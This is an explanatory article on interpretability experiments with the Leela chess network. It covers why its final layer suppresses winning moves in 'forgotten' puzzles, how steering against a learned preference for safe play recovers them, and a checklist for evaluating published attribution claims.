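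The value head gives another reason for caution about the word "forgotten". In these positions it predicts a win with a probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. The figure rises to 75.6% after the winning move is played. The final vectors therefore don't encode a high win estimate that the policy head fails to use. Either the last layer lowers the estimate, or it was never very high.

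### Measuring a preference for safety

In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the forcing solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that it has learned to prefer safe play, which is right in most positions but wrong in these. To measure this preference, they used the evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, which are handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety.

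If $c(s)$ is the value of a concept in position $s$, a move $m$ that leads to $s'$ changes it by $\Delta c_m = c(s') - c(s)$. The preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change, weighted by the probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ that the lens reads at that layer:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer gives 50% probability to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, 30% to a trade that doesn't affect it, and 20% to a sacrifice that worsens it by 60. Weighted by probability, the layer's preference for king safety is 10 + 0 − 12 = −2. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored attack. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

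For steering, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how the final preference changes with the residual stream at a given layer. They averaged this gradient over all squares of the 10,000 positions and scaled it to length 1, which gives one direction $v$ for each concept and layer. The intervention adds it to the vector at every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, v$$

Here $n$ is the average length of the vectors at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers against the concept.

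By the softmax formula, raising the logit of move $m$ changes the preference at the rate $\pi_m(\Delta c_m - \Delta c)$. In the example, this rate is 0.5 × 22 = +11 for the quiet move, 0.3 × 2 = +0.6 for the trade, and 0.2 × (−58) = −11.6 for the sacrifice. Steering against king safety therefore pushes the network toward the sacrifice and away from the quiet move.

The best setting made the model less sensitive to the opponent's threats, with $\alpha = -0.5$ after the second-last layer. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The strength was chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, across 200 random splits, so the gain doesn't come from picking the best of many settings. The gain was also much larger than with 50 random vectors put through the same procedure.

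### Testing the safety explanation

Random vectors are a weak control, especially here, because the steering direction comes from a gradient of the network's move preferences. The directions for other Stockfish concepts are a better control because they come from the same procedure. Many of them also improved the solve rate, but by less. When Sandmann and colleagues used the training half of each split to select from all concepts and layers, the result was a safety-related concept in all 200 splits and the opponent's threats after the second-to-last layer in 180, which is good evidence that the kind of preference matters.

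A concept might work only because it marks captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that separated these moves from others more clearly tended to steer better, and the correlation with the recovery of forgotten puzzles was 0.45. But three of the four safety-related concepts did better than this trend predicts, so safety probably adds something beyond the type of move, though the comparison covers only 31 concepts.

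Results on the general set count against the explanation. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gained puzzles were forgotten ones and about 240 were not. If steering only removed an obstacle to solutions the network had already found, the second number should be small. Nearly half of the gain therefore looks like a general push toward aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles because people select puzzles for their surprising tactics. Playing full games with steering on would show whether it improves the network's chess or only its puzzle results.

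Another result supports the original explanation better. Steering at layer 2 toward attacks on the opponent's king also raised the solve rate, to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the lens showed little change through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the winning move's gain in log-odds appeared only in the last layer. Steering at layer 2 therefore seems to work mainly by changing what the last layer does, which is expected if that layer normally suppresses the solution.

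Even so, successful steering doesn't show how Leela implements the preference. The direction comes from Stockfish's formulas and the network's output, so it would exist even if no part of Leela represented safety. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge having no precise description of the mechanism, and they ran the causal experiments on only one network. A next step would be to find the neurons in the last MLP that lower the winning moves and ablate them together. If these neurons implement a preference for safety, removing them should restore risky solutions, leave safe ones unchanged, and make the network lose games by taking risks that fail.

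The result for look-ahead is firmer. A component can raise a move's score without deciding which move is chosen, because other components can outweigh its effect. An explanation that includes only the look-ahead heads would wrongly predict that Leela chooses the winning move in all 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The usual tests wouldn't reveal this error if researchers ran them only on puzzles that Leela solves.

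### A checklist for published attributions

1. **What exactly does the number explain?** It could be a logit, a lead over one rival, a probability or the choice itself. A claim about why the network *played* a move should also say how often the intervention changes the top move.
2. **How did the researchers choose the positions?** Look for conditions that guarantee part of the result, such as using only solved puzzles. At least one test should use new positions, including some that the network gets wrong.
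3. **What replaced the ablated activations?** If the ranking of the parts changes between resampling and means, it isn't a stable property of the network.
4. **Did they measure the effects or estimate them?** Real patches should confirm the main gradient estimates and a random sample of low-ranked ones.
5. **How much of the score do the named parts reproduce alone?** Compare the result with random sets of the same size from the same layers. A score well above 1 suggests missing parts that oppose the move.
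6. **How much survives without them?** If most of the score remains, the explanation is incomplete. If removing single parts has no effect, joint ablations should follow before anyone calls those parts irrelevant.
7. **Could a related property explain the effect?** Random directions can't rule this out. A direction for a similar property, made by the same procedure, can.
8. **Did the name of a part survive a test it could have failed?** Look for positions in which rival explanations predict something else.
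9. **How much lies outside the units of the analysis?** For learned features, look for the variation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.
10. **Does the conclusion go beyond the intervention?** Steering shows that a direction can change the move. A claim that the network normally uses it needs evidence from unsteered runs, for example that removing the feature at its ordinary strength changes the move as predicted.
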